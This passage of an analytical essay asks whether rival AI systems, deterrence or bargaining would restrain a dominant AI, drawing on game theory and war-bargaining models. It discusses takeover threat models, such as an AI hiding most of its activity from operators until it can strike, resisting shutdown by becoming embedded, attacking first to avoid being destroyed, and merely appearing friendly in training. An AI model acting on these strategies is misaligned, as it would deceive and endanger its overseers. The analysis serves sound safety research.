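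Weaker rivals may also join forces against a leader, and Millidge compares such coalitions to frequency-dependent selection in evolution. When one species becomes very successful, others gain by specializing against it, and its advantage shrinks. Something similar could happen among AI developers, who would have good reason to study the leader's weaknesses. But species adapt over many generations, and coalitions also take time to form. In a takeoff of a few weeks, a leader might become stronger than all its rivals combined before they could unite.

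### Nuclear deterrence

A country that can answer any attack with a devastating nuclear strike is hard to dominate, however good its enemy's AI is. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed this in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. To remove the threat, an attacker would have to destroy all the other side's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications between its leaders and their weapons, or build missile defenses that could stop the retaliation.

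AI could help with each of these, most obviously by combining data from many sensors to locate hidden weapons. But submarines are very hard to find because radar barely works in seawater, the ocean is noisy, and navies design submarines to be quiet. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so destroying all but one would not protect the attacker. An attacker with an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines would destroy all ten only about 60 percent of the time. The defender can also respond with cheap measures such as decoys, netting over roads and faster mobile launchers. An attack on communications might be more promising, but an attacker can't rehearse either that or a disarming strike on the real target.

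A fast takeoff weakens some of these protections. Winter-Levy thinks the key question is whether AI turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. They could see an enemy filling the ocean with sensors and respond, but they might not notice that the enemy had become much better at interpreting data it already collected. Even then, he expects the laws of physics to remain an obstacle and governments to need time for testing and new military doctrine, especially when a mistake could mean nuclear war. An AI system acting for itself would have no doctrine to rewrite or public to persuade, so it might not face the delay governments face.

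Deterrence also works only against an enemy that others can identify and hurt. Kokotajlo suggested in Grace's reading group that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions rather than robots fighting humans. The AI would advise one of the factions and somehow be in charge at the end. A state's nuclear weapons would not protect it from an AI adviser that its leaders trusted.

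A leader might also become dominant without attacking anyone. A model from RAND compares rival blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. Under some conditions the blocs converge, but under others the leader reinvests its gains so effectively that followers can no longer catch up through policy or market competition. A follower with nuclear weapons could still refuse to obey such a leader, and would therefore remain a military peer. The leader would have reason to avoid provoking it, but much less reason to cooperate with it if it had little to offer in trade.

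These objections make a lone winner less likely than it is in the basic Lag-Attack-Defense model. They are strongest when the leader's gains are visible and depend on physical equipment, and weaker when the leader makes a sudden gain in software that others notice too late.

### Norms learned from humans

If one system wins, it will still deal with other agents, but none of them, alone or together, will be able to enforce a rule or agreement on it. It may still have learned a lot about morality from human text, as Millidge notes of language models, and training may have led it to act on what it learned. But unlike the woman who looks after her dead friend's dog, it would have no neighbors whose opinion mattered.

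On Millidge's account, an agent that could work out what to do in every case would have less need of moral rules. A dominant system might be in this position even with limited computing power, because much of the difficulty is predicting how others will respond, and their responses would no longer affect it. If it had kept its promises only because calculating each case was too hard, it could then stop keeping them.

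A system that valued honesty for its own sake would have no such reason to stop being honest. It could use its extra computing power to work out how to be honest in difficult situations, much as a good doctor uses new knowledge to treat patients better. Millidge's point therefore applies to rules that serve as shortcuts but not to genuine values. It doesn't establish which of the two training would produce, and a system might behave identically in either case until it had no peers left.

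Genuine values could still change afterward. Millidge argues that slack, meaning freedom from competitive pressure, mostly produces random drift, which tends to lead to strange results that we wouldn't value. A singleton would have more slack than any creature has ever had. It might prevent drift, much better than humans can, by comparing each new version of itself with a record of its earlier values. But the record would also preserve any mistakes in those values. If training had given it a slightly wrong idea of what kindness requires, nobody else could make it reconsider.

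Some good relationships do not depend on equality. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarizes a talk in which Richard Ngo suggested that future beings may differ enormously in intelligence and power, and that "healthy asymmetric" relationships, such as those between parents and children, will be important. But parents love their children because natural selection favored those who cared for their offspring, and relatives and neighbors often step in when that love fails. A dominant AI would need some other source of concern for weaker beings, and its training is the obvious candidate.

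A system without peers might still treat others well, but its conduct would depend on alignment. Life among peers would have influenced it only indirectly, by shaping the humans whose writing it learned from.

### A society of copies

A dominant system could run as millions of copies that interact constantly and are almost exactly equal in ability. These copies would resemble the society that the argument from peers requires, but they would form one only if they had different goals.

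In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and a defector gets 5 from a cooperator. If the exploited cooperator gets 0 and each copy cares only about the total, mutual cooperation is worth 6 and exploitation only 5. The copies will therefore cooperate even if they meet once and remember nothing. They may need conventions about who does which job, but they have no reason to defect and so no defection to punish. Copies like these would amount to a singleton however many there were.

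Copies of the system could diverge as they did different work. One that had spent years managing power stations would have different memories from one that had spent years designing medicines, and the two might come to disagree about how to use scarce computers. If each copy controlled resources that the others couldn't seize, they would be peers, with reasons to bargain and to care about their reputations. They would no longer be a singleton, because power would be divided among several agents.

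A system that wanted to keep control would probably try to stop this early. It could synchronize the copies' memories, inspect their internal states or delete those that had changed too much. Millidge mentions that AI agents might also merge into one agent with joint goals instead of trading with each other. Any of these would keep order without the promises and reputations that human morality developed around. If the copies did become a real society, their norms would at first cover only dealings among themselves and would not protect anyone else, just as a cartel's agreements don't protect its customers.

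### Distant civilizations

A system that dominates the Earth might not be the most powerful agent in existence. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever entity or entities have the dominant influence at the largest scale. These might be advanced alien civilizations, other superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite. He also thinks the host may have norms, and argues that we have moral and prudential reasons to respect them and to design any superintelligence to do the same.

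The prudential reason could apply even to a system with no rivals on Earth. It might one day meet an older civilization that judges it by its record, or it might already be in a simulation whose operators are watching. Bostrom also describes a subtler form of influence, in which distant agents predict how another agent will behave and treat what it cares about accordingly. A dominant system could therefore gain by behaving well even toward agents it never meets.

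However, Bostrom describes humanity as currently inferior to the host, and a newly dominant AI might start out in a similar position. The host could punish it without needing anything from it. The host would then be more like Hobbes's common power than an equal, and an AI that behaved well to avoid punishment would resemble a subject who obeys a ruler. Several civilizations, each dominant in its own region, might be peers, but they would have great difficulty building a relationship through ordinary dealings and would have to rely on predicting each other instead. If the nearest one were 1,000 light-years away, a message and its reply would take 2,000 years, and the 1,000 rounds in the earlier example would take two million.

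It is also unclear what the norms would require. Bostrom says the host may care about the welfare of individuals in places it doesn't control, which would favor kindness to humans. But he also lists several ways civilizations might share influence over the norms, including one that gives more powerful civilizations more votes. Norms that powerful civilizations made for themselves might offer little to anyone else. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply to Bostrom, objects that his idea rests on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AI systems and aliens would want and whether their thinking would converge.

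Even a small chance of an encounter could matter if the stakes were high enough. A system that saw a 1 percent chance of punishment would hold back if the punishment was more than 100 times as large as the gain from misbehaving. But this is the kind of case-by-case calculation that Millidge contrasts with having values. Bostrom himself notes that some prudential reasons for following moral norms depend on particular kinds of uncertainty that may not last as a civilization learns more. A superintelligence could investigate far better than humans can whether anyone was watching, and it would lose this reason for restraint if it became confident that nobody was.

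## Slow takeoff with many developers of similar strength

In a slow takeoff, other companies and governments would already be running systems almost as strong as the strongest one before it was built. It would have to deal with these peers from its first day, so it would have peers even without distant civilizations. The argument from peers is most likely to succeed in this scenario. But gradual progress might not keep many systems similar in strength, and even if it did, living among them might not amount to social embedding.

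### Why gradual progress might keep systems level

Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule that a slightly worse version of a technology comes first and does nearly as much. He thinks the best argument against slow takeoff is the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, yet groups of humans can far outcompete groups of chimpanzees, so a small improvement in AI might also make an enormous difference. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for skills such as doing science, so those skills could appear suddenly as a side effect of something else. AI developers, however, are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects them to get most of the gains gradually.

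Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a fast takeoff, agreed that precursors nearly always exist, but saw no reason to expect a precursor with 95 percent of the technology to have even 10 percent of the impact. He asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. He also pointed out that an AI able to hide 95 percent of its activity from its operators would do nothing suspicious because it might be caught, whereas one that could hide everything might strike.

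Smooth progress could therefore lead to a sudden change in behavior. But a threshold like this produces a lone winner only if the leader can act before other systems cross it. If five developers are each a week apart and a takeover takes six months to prepare, all five systems will have crossed the threshold long before the first is ready.

Even if Christiano is right about precursors, the leader may not have peers. A company's best system could have dozens of slightly weaker predecessors, all in that company's data centers. For the leader to have peers, someone else must control a comparable system at the same time, so techniques have to spread. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* reconstructs Christiano's reasoning. The runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they could fight back fairly well. They would also soon reach the leader's present level, although the leader would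 have advanced further by then. The page also quotes his view that a group using its AI in a very restricted way could not do anything decisive in such a world. Having close rivals could therefore put cautious developers at a disadvantage.

Techniques spread when researchers publish or change jobs, and rivals can study any model that a company releases. Currently, this keeps the best freely available models only months behind the leaders. Millidge mentions that AI systems could also pass each other model weights or internal representations directly, much as bacteria swap genes. This would help keep systems close in capability but would also make them more alike.

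Specialization could keep AI systems different from one another. Millidge argues that resources spent on one ability aren't available for another, so no organism can be best at everything. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes how many specialized AI services could together do what people might otherwise want from a single general system. A system that designs medicines but relies on others for chips has a lot to lose if they stop dealing with it. In the earlier threshold formula, specialization lowers P, the payoff after cooperation ends, and so makes cooperation easier to sustain.

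But current leading models are generalists, and Millidge himself thinks AI abilities are more uniform across fields than human ones. A chip-design system might learn to design medicines with a few weeks of training. Systems may then depend on each other mainly for things that are hard to copy, such as factories, private data and legal permissions.

### Coalitions against a leader

Millidge points out that being stronger than all rivals combined takes far more strength than being stronger than any one of them. He illustrates this with strategy games such as *Civilization*. Against computer opponents, a player who gets ahead can use extra land to support more soldiers and take still more land, until victory is all but certain. Human opponents see this coming and join forces against whoever is growing fastest. Kokotajlo thinks something similar happened in real history, and that in 1870, 1910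 and 1950 only the resistance of the other great powers kept any one of them from taking over the world.

Suppose five AI powers have strengths of 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15, that strengths add up, and that the stronger side wins any conflict. The leader can defeat any single rival, but a rival of 20 and a rival of 15 have 35 together, which is enough to beat it. The two weakest together can match it, and all four have 70. To be safe from all four together, the leader needs more than half of the total, so if the others don't grow, it has to grow from 30 to more than 70.

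Real coalitions waste some of their strength because members disagree, hold back or act too late. If a coalition can use only a fraction e of its combined strength, it fails once the leader's share of the total exceeds

e / (1 + e).

| Part of its strength that the coalition can use | Leader's share above which the coalition fails |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 50 percent |
| 80 percent | 44 percent |
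| 60 percent | 38 percent |
| 40 percent | 29 percent |

With 30 percent of the total, the leader would already win against a coalition that could use only 40 percent of its strength.

AI systems may coordinate better than people do. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, notes that people can maintain only about 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, whereas AI systems might maintain thousands or even millions. If so, the limit of about 150 members in the model of forager coalitions might not apply. AI systems that could read each other's code might also be able to verify a promise to join a coalition, which human allies can't do. However, the leader could use the same tools to recruit its own allies.

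The leader could also try to take its rivals one at a time. If it absorbs a rival of 15, it has 45 and the other three have 55, so they can still stop it. If it then absorbs the other rival of 15, it has 60 and the remaining two can't stop it. The rivals must therefore act by the time of the first conquest, but those not yet under attack may still hope to stay out of the fight. Each would also prefer to let the others fight. The two rivals of 20 are together strong enough to win without help, so the two weaker ones may leave the fighting to them.

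The leader could also recruit an ally by offering it a share of what they capture. If one of the rivals of 20 joins the leader, the sides are equal at 50, and a small advantage could decide the war. But if they won, the ally would be left alone with a stronger partner. It would need at least 30 of the 50 captured units to match the leader. A rival that thinks this far ahead should refuse any smaller offer, and Millidge's argument relies on rivals having this foresight.

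In the games, Millidge says, coalitions usually settle into two alliances of almost equal strength that fight each other for the rest of the game. This prevents a singleton, but it is a poor model of a moral society. Members of each alliance have reason to be reliable toward the allies they depend on, but they may have no such reason toward the enemy. Millidge recognizes that these games are zero-sum and that the real world usually isn't. He suggests that AI systems could avoid the stalemate by dividing resources in proportion to their strength. This would be better than permanent war, but it would give nothing to anyone without strength.

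### Snowballing and merging

Growth doesn't upset this balance if all five powers grow at the same rate. If each grows by 50 percent a year, the leader's absolute advantage widens, but its share remains 30 percent. Its share rises if its size lets it grow faster, for example because it can afford more chips. If it grows by 60 percent a year and the others by 40 percent, it will be stronger than the others combined after a little over six years, or less than five if their coalition wastes a fifth of its strength. If those rates were monthly, the rivals would have about six months to notice the danger and combine.

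Disloyal subordinates, as well as foreign rivals, have usually limited human empires. A pharaoh who wanted to conquer distant land had to rely on a general who might try to replace him and officials who might keep the taxes. Millidge thinks such problems limited empires more than foreign resistance did until about the seventeenth or eighteenth century, when European states became able to run large empires without constant revolts. An AI system could send a copy of itself and stay in close contact with it. If the copy remained loyal, the system could grow far beyond the size at which human organizations become hard to manage, and only other powers could stop it.

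Cooperation could also end the balance without a war. If AI systems can share internal states and agree on joint goals, some may gain more by merging than by trading. Millidge compares this to the stage in evolution when single cells combined into animals. Suppose the powers of 30, 20 and 20 merge. The new system has 70, and the two remaining powers have 30 between them. Those two might then join on almost any terms, because they could not defend themselves against it, and the result could be a singleton.

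Millidge is fairly hopeful about the values of a merged system, because no one would willingly join a mind whose goals they disliked. He thinks the system might have to develop something like liberalism, with values broad enough to attract many different members. Another possibility, which he credits to the researcher Andrew Critch, is a weighted combination of the members' goals. The three founders in the example might receive weights of 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. But the last two powers would have no good alternative to joining, so they could ask for very little, and the need for consent would mainly protect the founders' values.

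A merged system becomes a singleton only when its parts can no longer leave. Millidge also considers a looser arrangement, like that of slime molds, whose cells come together to reproduce and then disperse. If each part kept control of its own computers and could leave, the others would have to treat it well enough that it chose to stay. The parts would then remain peers, even if they acted together most of the time. A part that had handed over its computers would have to rely on the system's goodwill.

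### Many copies and few minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They expect AI to continue this pattern, with eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents, and they reject the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence. Agents can already split into copies, divide up a task and combine the results.

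They also find that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B each reason about hard problems through something like an internal debate, with different perspectives questioning and correcting one another. Strengthening this conversational pattern made the models more accurate, and training that rewarded only correct reasoning made the pattern more common.

This is decent evidence that argument helps reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the model has peers. The perspectives share the same parameters and work on the same problem, so none of them can gain by cheating another. A chess player who argues with herself about her next move may play better, but she isn't learning to keep promises. Similarly, a company could run a billion agents that argued, specialized and corrected each other while all serving the company's aims. Evans and his coauthors could be right that intelligence grows like a city even if one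 company controlled all of it.

Even with many developers, there may be far fewer minds than agents. Suppose five models run all the world's agents, with shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent. Two agents chosen at random will run on the same model about 29 percent of the time, roughly the same rate as with 3.5 equally common models. The models may also be similar, since developers train them on much of the same text and copy each other's methods.

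Copies of a model can still have conflicting interests. One might negotiate for a landlord and another for a tenant, and if each is loyal to its client, they will need ways to bargain and keep agreements. Sharing a model could make reputation matter more, because one copy that cheats gives everyone a reason to distrust the others. Whether this deters a copy from cheating depends on how much it, or its developer, cares about the other copies.

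Shared values make enforcement less reliable. If most systems tend to exploit the same kind of victim, they may not want to punish one that does. A coalition can restrain a leader only if its members object to what the leader is doing or fear that they will be next. Millidge hopes that developers will align their systems to somewhat different values that overlap on the essentials. The overlap would make it easier for the systems to agree on rules, and the differences would make it less likely that they all had the same flaw.

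Evans and colleagues want to build such checks deliberately, an approach they call *institutional alignment*. For example, a labor department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine whether a government agency's risk assessments met constitutional standards. People in a courtroom know what the judge, attorneys and jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles, and the researchers think AI agents will need similar roles and rules. But an audit is less useful if the auditor and the system it examines run on the same model and have the same blind spots. Institutions could also make AI systems behave well without giving them any concern for others. That might be enough while the institutions lasted, but under the argument from peers, an agent would keep its values even when nobody could enforce them.

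### Competition and ruthlessness

So far the argument has treated other powerful systems as a source of restraint. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, worried that they would have the opposite effect. He described *multipolar traps*, in which agents competing for one thing gain by sacrificing something else they value, until everyone is worse off. Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* summarizes one of his examples, in which a group of fishermen would benefit if everyone used filters, but they can't punish those who don't.

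Suppose there are 100 fishermen, and each filter costs its owner 3 and benefits every fisherman by 1. If all install filters, each gains 97. But any one of them would gain 99 by not installing his, so self-interested fishermen install none. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can win if people are, say, 95 percent selfish instead of completely selfish. A fisherman who gives others' gains 5 percent as much weight as his own will value a filter at about 6 and install it. But anyone who doesn't install one will end up 3 richer than he does. If the richest fishermen set the example for the next generation, this concern for others could disappear.

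Alexander proposes a "Gardener", an entity that optimizes for human values and is powerful enough to end the competition. This would be a singleton, so a good outcome would depend on its alignment. *Earth a Status Report*, a reply on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, warns that large systems also decay, and that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust remedy.

Hendrycks applies the worry about competition to AI. Natural selection requires variation, a way for traits to pass to later versions, and differences in how well variants spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that many developers making different systems will supply the variation, and that competition will decide which features become common. The variety that gives a system peers therefore also provides the variation that selection requires. Hendrycks gives the example of two AI systems,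 one easy to switch off and the other so embedded in daily operations that switching it off is inconvenient. The second is more likely to survive, even if nobody intended to favor systems that resist control.

He knows that cooperation has evolved in nature many times, but he thinks the mechanisms behind it probably won't help with AI and may backfire. Kinship is an example. Natural selection favors helping a full sibling, who shares half of one's genes, if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. For an exact copy, the gain only has to exceed the loss. Copies of a successful AI system could therefore be extremely generous to each other and have no similar reason to be generous to anyone else.

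Millidge traces human kindness to equally severe competition and sees the same pattern in companies and whole societies. He argues that a company whose employees all cheat it will lose to one that has found ways to stop them, and he notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Hendrycks's paper cites the biologist John Maynard Smith's point that generous populations reliably evolve members who exploit them. But this is a problem for unconditional generosity, and Millidge's argument is mostly about cooperation that includes some response to cheats.

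Suppose agents meet in random pairs for ten rounds, and in each round an agent can give up 1 to provide its partner with 3. If helpers always help, selfish agents do better, because they receive just as much help without giving up 10 per pairing. If helpers instead stop as soon as a partner fails to help them, two helpers who meet gain 20 each, while a selfish agent who meets a helper gains 3 in the first round and nothing after that. These conditional helpers do better on average than selfish agents if they make up more than about 6 percent of the population.

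Below 6 percent, the selfish agents win, so the initial mix of systems matters. Millidge therefore recommends that developers make as many systems as possible aligned, so that the aligned ones can combine against the others.

Conditional helping benefits the helper only when the recipient can return the favor. In earlier writing, Millidge himself worried that systems devoting everything to expansion would outgrow those that put some effort into helping humans. Suppose two systems start out equal. One grows by 10 percent a year and the other by 9.5 percent, because it uses the difference to help those who can never help it in return. After a century, the first is only about 1.6 times as large as the second, so the generous system could remain its peer for a very long time. At the same rates per month, the gap would grow that large in a little over eight years. Competition among peers could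 therefore preserve honesty in trade while wearing away charity, and this would happen sooner in a faster-growing economy.

All of this assumes that success in competition decides which systems spread. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Boudry (2025) objects that people currently decide this, and that AI development looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Breeders made most dogs friendly by refusing to breed aggressive ones, and AI companies likewise try to remove behavior that customers dislike. Fierce competition between companies needn't make their products ruthless. Boudry gives the example of airlines, which compete hard but have become much safer because passengers demand safety.

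But people can select only for what they can observe. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that human breeders act only on "external and visible characters". Training has the same limitation. Hendrycks notes that it rewards a model for giving answers that people believe are true. A system that only appears friendly may therefore spread as easily as one that is friendly.

Boudry agrees that it could be very dangerous to let superintelligent systems compete in a truly Darwinian environment. A slow takeoff might move gradually toward such an environment as companies let AI systems decide more of which models to train, copy and retire. While humans make those decisions, developers and customers may do more than other AI systems to keep a system well behaved. As human control weakened, whether a system gained more from cooperation or ruthlessness would depend increasingly on how other AI systems responded.

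## Intermediate cases in which rough equality is temporary

AI systems could have peers for years and then lose them. They would have time to develop cooperative norms, but those norms would only really be tested later, when one system could break them without much fear of the others. This could happen in at least four ways, which differ in who the peers are and how much warning they get.

### Four ways for the window to close

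Progress might be gradual for years and then accelerate suddenly, perhaps once AI systems do most AI research. Until then, the leading developers' systems would be rough equals, and the leader could pull ahead very late. In the earlier growth equation with p = 2, capability becomes infinite on a particular date. If four followers are each four months behind the leader, and strength is proportional to capability, the leader is only 17 percent stronger than each follower two years before that date. It doesn't become stronger than all four combined until about 40 days before it. A coalition would have to form by then, but rivals who judged by the first few years would see little reason to form one.

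AI might instead improve quickly inside laboratories while spreading slowly outside them. Suppose a company releases each model six months after finishing it. If capability doubles every year, its best internal system is about 1.4 times as capable as its best public one. If capability doubles every two months, it is eight times as capable. Public systems from different companies could then be peers, trading with each other and building reputations, while a much stronger system in one of the laboratories took no part. This rough equality ends when a company deploys its stronger system, which outsiders may not anticipate. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images help a government estimate the size of a rival's data centers but don't show which algorithms run in them.

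In another pattern, two or three developers keep pace with each other while everyone else falls far behind. The leaders are peers, and the rest matter mainly because they can take sides. Suppose two leaders have 48 and 47 percent of all strength and ten smaller powers share the remaining 5 percent. Together, the ten can decide a conflict between the leaders, so both leaders have some reason to treat them well, although either could safely ignore any one of them. This balance is fragile because the stronger leader needs only a little over two more percentage points before it can defeat everyone else combined. In the earlier example with five powers, the leader had to go from 30 percent to more than half. If the two leaders fall out, neither has another comparable partner to turn to, so partner choice does little to keep either of them honest.

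A takeoff that stays slow can also end in dominance. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Kaj Sotala argued that an AI could take over without being vastly more intelligent than everyone else. It would need one offensive capability that overcame other people's defenses, and enough practical skill to keep itself running afterward. His example is an AI that is very good at biological warfare but only moderately good at logistics and production. If attack is easier than defense, a fairly small edge in one such field may be enough.

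In that case, humans and other AI systems remain the AI's peers for as long as it depends on what they run. An AI that needs electricity from human power stations would lose it by destroying the society that operates them. Vadim Kosoy, a reader of Sotala's post, noted that this protection will weaken as people automate more of their infrastructure. The period of rough equality might therefore last for decades and end without any jump in intelligence. When it ends also depends on the AI's goals. Sotala observes that an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could use very destructive methods, while one that cares about the people now alive would need subtler methods and probably more ability. He adds that an AI that expected humans to destroy it might attack before it was sure that it could rebuild.

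### Promises that growth undermines

That last possibility is part of a more general problem. An agent that expects to outgrow its partners can promise to keep today's terms, but once it is stronger it will be able to demand terms that favor it more. If the partners see this, they may prefer to fight while they still have a good chance of winning.

The standard analysis comes from research on war between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that fighting wastes resources they could have shared. Suppose one side has a 60 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake. War is then worth 48 percent of the total to that side and 32 percent to the other, so both would do better with any division that gives the first side between 48 and 68 percent. This *bargaining model of war* implies that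 states need a special reason to fail to reach such a deal. Fearon thought there were essentially two such reasons. Each side may have private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or the sides may agree about everything and still be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

Shifting power creates the second problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed how large a shift has to be. Let B be the total value, from now on, of what the two sides are dividing. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each could secure for itself by fighting in period t, and let δ be the weight they give to the next period relative to this one. If side 1 is the one gaining strength, bargaining fails when

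δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is how much the rising party's prospects in a war improve in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two parties would save by not fighting. If the improvement is larger than the saving, the rising party can't credibly offer the other enough to make waiting worthwhile.

Suppose two powers divide an income of 1 each year and give each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before, so the whole stream is worth 10. War destroys a fifth of it, leaving 8 for the winner. The rising power has a 20 percent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 1.6 to it and 6.4 to its rival, and the surplus from avoiding war is 2. The rising power's chance of winning will eventually reach 80 percent.

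If the whole shift happens within a year, the rising power can get 6.4 by fighting next year, so it can't credibly promise its rival more than 3.6 of the 10 from then on. Even if it hands over all of this year's income, its rival gets only 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24 by waiting. Powell's condition holds because 0.9 × 6.4 − 1.6 = 4.16, which exceeds the surplus of 2. The declining power therefore attacks, even though both sides know that war will destroy a fifth of everything.

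| Time the shift takes | Rise in the chance of winning per year | Most the declining power can get by waiting | What it gets by fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60 points | 4.2 | 6.4 | war |
| 5 years | 12 points | 6.2 | 6.4 | war |
| 20 years | 3 points | 8.3 | 6.4 | peace is possible |

The same total shift can happen peacefully if it is spread over twenty years. The rising power could give its rival 86 percent of the income in the first year and slightly less each year after that, reaching 40 percent in the twentieth. Each year, the rival would do at least as well by accepting its share as by fighting.

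The five-year case is less reassuring because a declining power that looks five years ahead still prefers to fight, even though the yearly shift is too small to meet Powell's condition in any single year. Krainin (2015) derived a more general condition, which implies that slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. Avoiding sudden jumps is therefore not enough, since a steady change can be dangerous if it is large overall and the years before it finishes are worth too little to compensate the side that is losing ground.

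Patience makes war more likely. If the two powers gave each year 0.99 times the weight of the year before, even the twenty-year shift would lead to war, because a few good years now would count for little against a permanently weaker position. In the repeated games described earlier, agents that cared more about the future found it easier to cooperate, but that result assumed that their relative strength stayed the same. AI systems with very long horizons might therefore cooperate very well with stable equals but be dangerous to a system that was overtaking them.

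Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it expects no attack. The problem comes from what the rising side will be able to demand, so it can arise even when neither side distrusts the other's motives. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans. Russia might have preferred to promise restraint, but Austria could not have enforced the promise once Russia had grown stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

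Powers that aren't growing can face a similar problem if attacking first brings a large advantage. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each shoot the other in the back if they could. Repetition doesn't help, because the victim can't retaliate later. In Powell's analysis, a side that bargains gives some power to its opponent by giving up the first strike. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and the two sides are otherwise equal, patient agents can't keep the peace when striking first gives either side more than a 62.5 percent chance of winning. Rough equality in strength therefore protects less if most conflict takes place through software and the first successful intrusion decides it.

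Two leaders might also fight because staying ready for war is expensive, which Powell treats as a separate mechanism. If each leader has to spend 30 percent of its income forever to deter the other, and a war would destroy only 20 percent once and for all, both could expect to gain from fighting. An arms race between two AI powers could lead to war for this reason even if neither was gaining on the other.

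### War between AI systems and humans, or between states

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours and whose power is roughly equal to humanity's. Goldstein expects AI to keep gaining strength as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and possibly faster once AI improves itself. Humans would then have a reason to attack before AI grew stronger, and AI systems that anticipated this would have a reason to attack even earlier.

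Some of the most obvious compromises between humans and an AI would shift power. The AI becomes stronger if humans let it improve itself and weaker if it accepts an off switch. Goldstein sees no obvious middle way, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift power to a limited extent. But bargaining can survive limited shifts. In a model of bargaining over territory that Powell discusses, two sides never fight if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, because they can keep adjusting the terms. War becomes possible when a concession changes the balance abruptly, as when one side gives up a mountain pass. Computing power seems closer to ordinary territory, since humans could grant it a few chips at a time, while a skill that makes an off switch useless would be more like the mountain pass.

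Goldstein also thinks the two sides would probably disagree about who would win. Tests measure AI ability poorly, nobody has fought such a war, and many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile. The two sides may not be able to settle the disagreement by sharing what they know. In 1904, Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances against Russia at about even, while Russian leaders were almost certain that Russia would win. According to Fearon, Japan couldn't correct them without revealing how it planned to fight. An AI system that had found a security flaw in a rival's computers would face the same problem, because revealing the flaw would let the rival fix it.

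A war might also be hard to limit once it began. Human armies have often respected boundaries that both sides recognize, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein calls these focal points and notes that they work best when each side has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in exchange for the AIs sparing ours.

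His analysis applies only to a middle range of AI ability, because a side that is far more capable than the other has little reason to bargain. If the doubling time is short enough, AI systems could pass through that range in weeks, leaving little time for the bargaining or the war he describes. He also treats humanity and AI as two sides, but with many developers, each alliance may be more likely to include both humans and AI systems.

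Delaney makes a similar argument about states. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of then gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could hold such a country to its earlier treaties. Other countries might accept the superintelligence if they could be sure of keeping their independence and sharing in the new wealth, which they would find far more attractive than risking a nuclear war. Without that assurance, Delaney thinks, they could have a strong selfish reason to attack first.

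Readers of his essay disagreed. One, who had studied the question for a while, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 percent, mainly because removing an enemy's ability to strike back is hard. Another expected other governments to see advanced AI as a mostly harmless commercial product whose military uses would grow slowly, much as they once saw computers.

For very patient powers, the condition for war simplifies to a rise in one side's chance of winning of more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of what is at stake that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent, the rise must be more than 25 percentage points. For two evenly matched states, Delaney's estimate of a 50 percent chance that one gains certain victory raises that state's expected chance of winning by 25 points, which is right at the threshold. His critic's estimate of 10 percent raises it by only 5. A nuclear war would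 destroy much more than a fifth of what is at stake. If it destroyed half, the required rise would be 100 points, which is impossible for evenly matched states. The danger of a deliberate preventive war between nuclear powers may therefore be smaller than Delaney fears, but sabotage destroys much less than war, so the same reasoning makes it attractive for far smaller shifts in power.

### Norms or patience

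An agent that wants to dominate the others has good reason to behave well until it can. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest (2026), examines this problem for the United States, which might want to convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest argue that making a large sacrifice wouldn't demonstrate good intentions, because an aggressive state would be willing to sacrifice at least as much. It would gain more than a restrained state from avoiding a preventive war, since it could go on to dominate everyone.

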